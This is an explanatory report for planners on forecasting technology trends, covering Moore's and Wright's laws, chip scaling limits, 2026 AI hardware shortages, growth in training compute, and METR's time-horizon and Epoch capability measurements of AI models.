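Moore's law in its general form relates progress to time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, related it instead to cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to Z^(−w), where Z is cumulative production and w is a constant for each technology. Each doubling of Z therefore cuts cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), which economists call the learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.85 for transistors, so each doubling cut their cost by about 44 per cent.

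Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from past data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula, which combined the date with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

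Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart. If production grows exponentially, so does cumulative production, so its logarithm rises steadily with time. When cost falls at a rate μ and cumulative production Z grows at a rate r, cost is proportional to Z^(−μ/r), which is Wright's law. For transistors, μ was 0.498 and r was 0.582 per year on the logarithmic scale. The ratio μ/r is 0.86, almost exactly the exponent w that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly.

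The same group derived error margins for Wright's law and tested them on 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though they gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Cumulative production is a running total, so booms and slumps in yearly output barely affect it. For a business-as-usual forecast, Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate.

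Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative transistor production grew for ten years at half the rate in the data, the cost of transistors would still fall about 145-fold by Moore's law, but only 12-fold by Wright's law. Solar power faces such a slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 at their present growth rates, so their growth has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour by Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars by Wright's law with plausible slower growth. They consider the choice between the laws an open question.

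### Whether building more causes progress

A small buyer can treat the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law as a question of accuracy, but for a government or a very large firm, which law is right also determines what its spending achieves. If Moore's law is right, prices fall on schedule whatever anyone orders, so a buyer can wait. If Wright's law describes a cause, building more makes the technology cheaper sooner, and the price stops falling if every buyer waits. Future cost then depends partly on how much the planner chooses to produce. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on dividing investment among technologies, makes this dependence explicit. Farmer drew the policy conclusion that "we have more control over these things than we might think" in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*.

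The correlation between production and cost does not prove that producing more lowers cost, because cheaper products also sell better. Cost could fall for unrelated reasons, such as discoveries in other industries, and the lower cost could then increase production. Adding a time trend to the regression would normally separate these explanations, but it fails when cumulative production grows steadily over time, because the regression cannot distinguish the effect of production from that of time.

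Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered mostly what the battlefield required, whatever the price. Output rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with time. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, yet the labour needed per car continued to fall.

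Their data included 152 monthly series on labour productivity and unit costs for more than 500 products. They attributed about half of the average fall in cost to production experience and half to the passage of time. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same rough split. If the split also held for transistors, and the growth of cumulative production were halved, cost would fall about 41-fold over ten years, compared with 145-fold if only time mattered and 12-fold if only experience did. But a wartime vehicle plant is very different from a chip factory, and the effect of experience varied widely even among the wartime products. A planner who wants to subsidise production of a product therefore needs evidence on that product.

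An ambitious building programme may speed up progress, but it also makes the forecast of that progress less certain. In the error formula for Wright's law, an error in the estimated w matters more when future production grows faster than past production did. In the earlier example, K was 0.2 and both t and m were ten years. If cumulative production had grown steadily and the planner now doubles its growth rate, the t²/m term quadruples from 10 to 40. The margin widens from a factor of 2.4 to 4.1, before any allowance for correlated shocks.

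### Trends that grow faster than exponentially

The forecasts so far assume a constant average growth rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested that assumption on six long data series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). Three of the series measure how much information people could store, how fast they could transmit it and how fast they could calculate, and the other three measure the corresponding costs. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time became shorter and statistical tests rejected a constant growth rate.

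Nagy and colleagues fitted a hyperbola whose doubling time falls linearly to zero at a finite date, the finite-time singularity. They also fitted two curves that never reach infinity: a pair of exponentials joined at a break, like the one Nordhaus found, and Kurzweil's curve, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. They scored the curves with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the margin was too small to decide between them.

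The study is therefore good evidence that progress in information technology sped up over more than a century. It isn't evidence for a finite-time singularity, because curves without one fit about as well. Nagy and colleagues also found the estimated singularity dates too uncertain to use. A small error in the doubling time can move the date by decades. In a made-up example where the doubling time was 4 years in 1950 and 2 years in 2000, a straight line through the two reaches zero in 2050. If the figure for 2000 was 2.5 years instead, the line reaches zero in 2083.

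No machine can store or calculate an infinite amount, so even if the curve fit the data much better, the trend would have to break before the date when it reaches infinity. Nagy and colleagues treat the technological singularity as a separate matter, and their data contain no information about whether it will happen.

The study compared how well curves fit past data but did not test their forecasts. People who fit curves to AI time horizons (the length of task an AI system can complete) disagree about the same choice of curve and have far fewer years of data. For a plan of five or ten years, the random walk with a constant average rate is safer because its forecasts have passed tests. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less. The slower recent growth in supercomputer speed is another reason not to base a budget on a century's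 acceleration.

### Technologies that left no long series

All of these tests used technologies with years of records. "History is written only about the victors," Nordhaus told Scientific American, and technologies that failed in the market never enter the data.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They decided which to drop using each complete series. Someone forecasting from the middle of a series could not have known which technologies would later fail the test, so their errors would probably be larger than the ones Farmer and Lafond measured. The results held when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the remaining 53 technologies at random, but the half they kept came from the same selected group.

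Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias in their test. They took their series from earlier work on experience curves, so it covered only technologies that someone had already thought worth plotting. They also kept only products whose output was growing, which excludes declining industries, where Moore's and Wright's laws would differ most.

A planner who extrapolates the cost of transistors can worry less about this, since transistors have decades of data. A new kind of chip may have only a few years of good results, and with only three yearly changes to estimate K from, the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula is infinite. The successor technologies that Kurzweil counts on have even less of a record, and no error margin calculated from the old technology's data covers the chance that they fail to appear.

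## How to judge whether a hardware trend will last

The error formulas describe how far a trend is likely to stray while the process behind it continues. To judge whether that process will stop, a planner has to know what causes the growth and how much each further doubling costs.

### Growth in chips, systems and users

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued in 2017 that computing grew exponentially for so long because it grew at three levels at once: chips, whole systems and users. Chips are unusually easy to improve because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. If engineers cut the length and width of each part by 30 per cent, twice as many fit. The rest of the computer has to keep up, since a faster processor sits idle if the memory can't supply data quickly enough or the software has too little work to share out. People also have to buy the new computers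 in growing numbers, because their money pays for the next chip factory.

Denning and Lewis, like Kurzweil, expected new technologies to take over as old ones levelled off. In their account, firms cause this by switching technologies when the old one gives diminishing returns, and could keep doing so for decades.

Nearly ten years later, computing is still growing exponentially, but several of its trends have slowed. The speed of the fastest supercomputer now doubles every 25 months, rather than every 15. By 2018, Intel's processors had about a fifteenth of the transistors that Moore's law predicted, almost four doublings behind, although the largest chips from other makers were still close to the prediction. Denning and Lewis explained why growth might continue, but planners also need to know how fast it will be.

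Their model of users also has a built-in limit. Each user persuades others to adopt the technology at a constant rate, so adoption follows an S-curve and levels off once few non-users are left. After that, sales can grow only if each user buys more computing. AI has created that kind of demand, but that demand doesn't follow from the model.

### How Dennard scaling ended

The end of Dennard scaling shows how one cause of a trend can fail while the others continue. Under Dennard's rule, smaller transistors produced no extra heat per unit of chip area if engineers lowered the voltage in proportion to the transistors' size. Transistors kept shrinking, but engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the same rate.

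A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts multiplies this leakage by ten, whatever the transistor's size. But lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor switch more slowly, so engineers had to choose between leakage and speed.

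The gate's insulating layer had also become too thin. Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) puts the two limits at a supply voltage of about 1 volt and an insulator seven atoms thick. Significant current leaks through an insulator thinner than that.

Chip makers had already departed from Dennard's rule in the 1990s. According to Horowitz (2014), voltage fell only with about the square root of transistor size, while clock speed rose with about the inverse square of size. If a transistor's length shrinks by a factor of 0.7, its capacity to hold charge and its squared voltage each fall to 0.7 of their old values, and its clock speed doubles. Power depends on the product of these three, which hardly changes, so the transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per unit area doubles with each generation.

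Cooling systems could not keep up with the rising heat for long, so clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, and from about 2004 chipmakers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip.

Engineers later solved much of the leakage problem with new insulators and with FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised strip of silicon. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated the leakage for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. With older flat transistors, the chip would lose about 520 watts of its 700-watt power budget while idle. With the lowest-leakage FinFETs, it would lose about a hundredth of a watt. Yet supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, and Dennard scaling did not return.

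Specialised chips gave engineers another way to get more computing from the same power. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and interpret instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) applies each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads that energy over more calculations, but it runs fewer kinds of program well. Designers can remove this overhead only once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still has roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplying circuit needs, which suggests that specialisation can yield at most about another tenfold gain.

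### What more processors can replace

A faster clock speeds up every program, but extra cores help only where software can divide the work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and n processors share the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are spent on steps that depend on one another. A hundred processors finish the other 95 hours in 0.95 hours, so the whole job takes 5.95 hours. A thousand processors take 5.1 hours, and adding more can't bring the time below 5 hours. Doubling the speed of each of the hundred processors instead cuts the job to just under 3 hours.

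Extra processors are much more useful when the job can grow. If the sequential part of a 100-hour run stays at 5 hours, a thousand processors can do 95,000 processor-hours of divisible work in the remaining 95 hours. They complete about 950 times as much work as one processor would in the same 100 hours.

AI training has benefited from extra processors because they can work on different examples at the same time. But each update to the model's parameters builds on the one before, and a language model normally produces an answer one fragment after another. A planner can therefore count on extra processors to train larger models or serve more users, but they do much less to speed up a long chain of dependent steps.

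### The rising cost of staying on trend

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the earnings of graduates to get an effective number of researchers. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that growth per researcher fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year.

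The size of the increase depends on which research spending is included. Using patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors lowered the factor to 8. For Intel alone it was 347, but Intel was a young company in 1971 with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. The calculation also assumes that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, which probably makes the decline in each researcher's contribution look too small, because any slowdown in that growth would mean a steeper decline.

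At the main estimate's rate, the research effort needed to maintain the same pace doubles about every ten years, so the industry would need about 40 per cent more researchers in five years. If it stopped adding researchers and their productivity kept falling at 6.8 per cent a year, the doubling time for transistors would lengthen from two years to four in about a decade. The slowdown could be milder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast. If so, an industry that did less research would also use up the easier ideas more slowly.

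The cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. At that rate, if a leading-edge factory costs 20 billion dollars now, a new one in five years would cost about 48 billion. Chip sales would have to grow by 19 per cent a year just to keep the cost of one new factory at the same share of revenue.

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, account for part of this cost. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. An EUV machine costs 200 million dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). The newest type, which can print finer detail, costs 400 million, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. Samsung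 and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC plan to use it for mass production by 2028.

A hardware trend can continue despite rising costs. Moore's law did so for four decades because the market for chips grew too. But rising costs make the trend depend on continued growth in sales, so a long slump could slow it even if engineers still knew how to make better chips.

### How far chips are from the physical limits

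Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit.

Conventional chips can never close that gap. A transistor needs at least ten times the Landauer energy to hold its state reliably, and each operation switches many transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires between them, which takes energy that depends on wire length and voltage. Making the wires thinner hardly reduces it. Ho and colleagues assigned a plausible range to each of these quantities and drew random combinations from them. They estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, with a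 one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, a 200-fold gain will take 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, conventional chips would reach their limit around 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 with the wider range. Progress would probably slow before then, since the easier savings come first.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that Landauer's limit would stop the trend within 15 to 60 years. Its most pessimistic calculation, which gave less than 18 years, assumed that every transistor in a processor discards a bit in each computation and that efficiency keeps doubling at Koomey's historical rate. With the slower doubling seen since 2000, the same calculation gives up to 30 years.

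Chips could get around Landauer's limit with reversible computing, in which the output always contains enough information to reconstruct the input. Engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially to recover the energy that transistors now lose as heat. A planner should treat reversible computing as a possible new technology with its own costs and risks, rather than assume it will continue the present trend.

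A silicon transistor also cannot be smaller than an atom. Denning and Lewis cited a calculation in which transistors could shrink until about 2036, when they would approach the Compton wavelength of the electron. That length is 0.0024 nanometres, about a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, so the calculation does not support their optimism.

The names of manufacturing processes can also mislead planners. Neighbouring gates in the "3 nanometre" process are about 48 nanometres apart. In the industry forecast that Ho and colleagues used, this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If both dimensions shrank in that proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Doubling every two years for fifteen years would require about 180 times as many. Most further growth in transistor count would therefore have to come from other methods, such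 as stacking transistors in layers or joining several chips in one package.

### What limits AI computing in 2026

The physical limits are probably a decade or more away, but buyers in 2026 already can't get all the AI chips they want. Among the supply limits, the shortage of lithography machines has the clearest dates. In October 2026, six months after its chief executive promised to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", ASML said it would be unable to meet demand fully in 2027 and 2028, as Jacob reported. It planned to raise annual capacity for its standard EUV machine to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Khaleej Times adds that ASML was looking for perhaps a dozen more machines, and that the first phase of its new site would not open until 2029.

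Advanced packaging is also scarce. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, puts processors and fast memory side by side in one package so that data can move between them quickly. CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" in July, according to the headline of *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). It was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), which also reported shortages in TSMC's two most advanced chip-making processes.

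The estimates of future packaging capacity differ:

- Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. (A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips.)
- AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, and advises chip designers to expect a bottleneck until at least 2028. It is a newsletter that summarises other outlets, so its date is weak evidence.

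The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need about 180,000 wafers a month from TSMC in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*, a Taiwanese news report. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 during that year, it will average just under 180,000, leaving TSMC no spare capacity. DIGITIMES also expects some orders to move to other packaging firms because TSMC is full. Packaging will probably remain scarce through 2027. A shortage in 2028 depends more on how fast demand grows.

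The evidence on memory and electricity gives no comparable end dates. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* reports that AI data centres are taking more of the memory supply and that phones and laptops have already become more expensive. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Khaleej Times, says the availability of power constrains new data centres.

A rough calculation shows why electricity could limit growth in computing for longer than the other constraints. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while energy efficiency has improved by 40 per cent a year. If that efficiency gain applies to all the chips sold, the power needed to run each new quarter's chips rises by almost 80 per cent a year, or 18-fold in five years. Data centres can take a larger share of the existing supply for a while, but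 no large electricity grid grows nearly that fast.

These shortages could also end early if customers cancel orders. Some investors doubt that AI will earn enough to justify the spending, and higher interest rates would make data centres harder to finance. ASML's orders are somewhat more reliable evidence because it demands large down payments.

A shortage means delays and higher prices for buyers. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may raise the price of advanced wafers by 5 to 10 per cent in 2027, and that some costs could rise by as much as 25 per cent for customers who want more than their allocation. TSMC has not confirmed this. A 10 per cent rise in the price of a finished AI chip would cancel about four months of improvement at the usual 30 per cent a year, and a 25 per cent rise would cancel about ten months. The planner should lower the forecast for those years but needs other evidence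 before lowering the long-run growth rate.

### A checklist for the planner

1. What drives the trend? Measure each cause separately and find the one closest to its limit. If part of the past gain came from shorter number formats, for example, leave that part out of the forecast once the software cannot use anything shorter.
2. Who pays for it? Identify the buyers whose money funds the research and factories, and check whether their spending can continue to grow. If a few companies building data centres provide most of it, make a second forecast in which they cut back.
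3. What will it cost in five years? Include research, factories, machines and electricity. If the total grows faster than the buyers' likely spending, lengthen the doubling time from the year when the money runs short.
4. What would replace it? Look for a successor that someone already manufactures, and test it on the planner's own software. If there is none, work out what happens when the trend stops. For the power-limited data centre, five years of efficiency gains at 40 per cent a year multiply its computing by 5.4, but gains that end after two years only double it.

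## What the trends in AI systems show

AI developers have increased training compute much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 per cent range of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth, and the other causes have their own limits.

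### Spending, better chips and longer training

A developer can get more compute by spending more on hardware, buying better hardware, or running it for longer. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a leading training run grows 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

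*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts the hardware cost of a run in chip-hours, so doubling the length of a run doubles its hardware cost. Multiplying cost growth by the growth in training time would therefore count the extra time twice. In an analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.53-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 1.37 to 1.71. If the 3.5-fold figure is also based on chip-hours, dividing it by 1.53 leaves 2.3-fold growth in spending on the hardware in use at any one time.

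Algorithmic efficiency is also improving. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts as algorithmic efficiency any improvement in algorithms, data quality or training techniques that lets a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, cited an estimate that it improves 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capabilities with the old methods.

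| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on hardware in use at one time | 2.3 | 12 |
| Longer training | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Price-performance | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Training compute (the three above multiplied) | 5.2 | 140 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 | 16 |
| Effective compute | 13 | 2,200 |

At Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth a year, training compute would grow 64-fold to 216-fold over the three years. That range does not account for future shocks.

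The efficiency figure is the least certain in the table. It predates reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, so it leaves out any gains from that training. Multiplying it by compute also assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally.

The 49 per cent growth rate for price-performance is a weak basis for a five-year forecast, because it is a three-year average that depends on one product generation. Epoch AI reports that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over five years, 49 per cent growth would multiply the money-limited data centre's computing by 7.3, compared with 3.7 at the 30 per cent used earlier. The firm could keep 3.7 as its central figure and note that 7.3 is near the top of its existing range of 1.8 to 7.5.

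### Which of these can continue

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because each run uses the chips, methods and budget available when it starts. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training L years before it. The run gains effective compute at a constant rate, which is e^(−gL) times the rate available at the release date, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Total effective compute is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L is 1/g. In the table, the three factors together grow about 8.5-fold a year, so g is ln 8.5, or 2.14, and the best length is a little under six months.

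Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Compute would then grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, or about 40-fold over three years instead of 140-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

The supply of new chips is then the problem, because their total computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the total computation in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and longer training accounts for a factor of 1.53, the computing power the run uses at any one time must still grow 3.3-fold a year. Its share of the new chips therefore grows by about 30 per cent a year. If training time stops growing and developers keep up the fivefold pace, the share doubles every year.

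Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. But at 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from one billion dollars today to 43 billion in three years. The 2024 study found slower growth, 2.6-fold a year at cloud rental prices, with a 95 per cent range of 2.1 to 3.2. A planner who extrapolates training compute is now assuming that spending will rise faster than that study measured.

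### How METR measures a time horizon

A planner wants to know what AI models can do as well as how much compute goes into them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures this ability by how long tasks take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the experts' working time, and the model may finish the task much faster.

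The measurement starts with how long people take to complete tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each scored by a program. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task in total, and METR averages the successful times on a logarithmic scale. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

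The AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger model has a larger a, and b describes how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50 per cent, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

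Suppose b is 0.6, so that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success to 55 per cent of what they were. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 35 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task. Its chance rises to 80 per cent, or odds of four to one, on tasks about a fifth as long as its horizon (12 minutes), and to 95 per cent on tasks about a thirtieth as long (two minutes).

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use the dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth on the chart comes from the data.

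### The values and their error margins

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The table's value for OpenAI's o3 comes from that study, and the other values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
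| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. The published rate depends on the starting date. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also re-estimated 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old error margins. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 20 per cent cut equals less than six weeks of progress, so it hardly affects a plan.

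The margin of error on the newest models is much more serious. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the three-hour estimate for GPT-5 is right, the doubling time between the two models was three months on the central estimate, but about eight months at the bottom of the interval and six weeks at the top. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be real or due to chance.

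METR can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original tasks as one second to 16 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When a model fails few tasks, one or two long tasks can change the estimate greatly, and the 50% point may be longer than any task in the set. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model it added to that version of the chart.

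### The dispute over the shape of the curve

METR found that its exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, objected that METR had dismissed the S-curve too quickly. They fitted one to the 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on their curve growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

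The comparison favours the S-curve because squared error in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4 is wrong by a factor of two, but its squared error is just 16. If the curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of 162 minutes instead of 180, the squared error is 324, even though the estimate is off by only 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about 40 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

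METR fitted its line to minimise logarithmic errors over the whole period, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes and then scored both in minutes. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters to METR's two. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer the S-curve only as a plausible alternative.

Later models provide a better test of the single S-curve, and they contradicted it within months. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The o3 model, released seven weeks before that point, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the curve's ceiling should be between three and four hours. GPT-5.2 reached about six hours in December 2025, and even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

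Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. Basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. As in Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies, growth in one factor can make up for the slowdown in the other, but in this model growth ends unless a third factor arrives.

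The two-factor forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then falls below it. By then, the leading models had passed the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure, so the old chart could not show which forecast was right. METR has since added longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November. This is evidence against an early plateau, but only a few months had passed. Continued growth could also mean that a third factor had emerged, in which case the two-factor theory would still hold even though its forecast was wrong.

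### Whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress

METR fits a logistic curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

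Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting their curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Their estimates beat the standard ones on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was in models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so the 2026 values stand, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than METR's, and a planner who extends the line to month-long tasks assumes that it won't.

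Near its 50 per cent horizon, a model can do some tasks dependably and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each attempt. In their data, when a model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. The standard statistical model, which treats attempts as independent, predicts about 60 per cent. A second try therefore rescues fewer failures than an even chance would imply, and a firm gains more by finding out which tasks the model can do dependably than by paying for repeated attempts.

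### An index of capability

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The best models then score near the maximum, and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a hard new test can replace an easy old one on the same scale.

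The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026.

The index has risen in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, but the two can describe the same progress. Statistical models like the one behind the index measure ability on a scale where each step of the same size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability this way from METR's tasks, it rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of METR's horizons, so exponential growth in task length corresponded to linear growth in ability. The straight line is therefore not evidence that AI progress is slower than the METR chart implies, nor is the exponential evidence that ability itself is growing explosively.

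An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so a firm cannot convert 14 points into hours of work saved. The index is more useful for detecting a change in the pace of progress, because it does not depend on one set of tasks.

### What a fixed level of performance costs

Prices for AI have fallen much faster than prices for chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the price halves in under four months. Chips improve by 49 per cent a year, which accounts for little of this fall, so most of it must come from smaller and more efficient models or from sellers accepting lower margins.

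These figures help a planner when an existing model can already do the task but is still too expensive to run on a large scale. They help much less when the task needs the newest model, since no earlier price exists for that level of performance.

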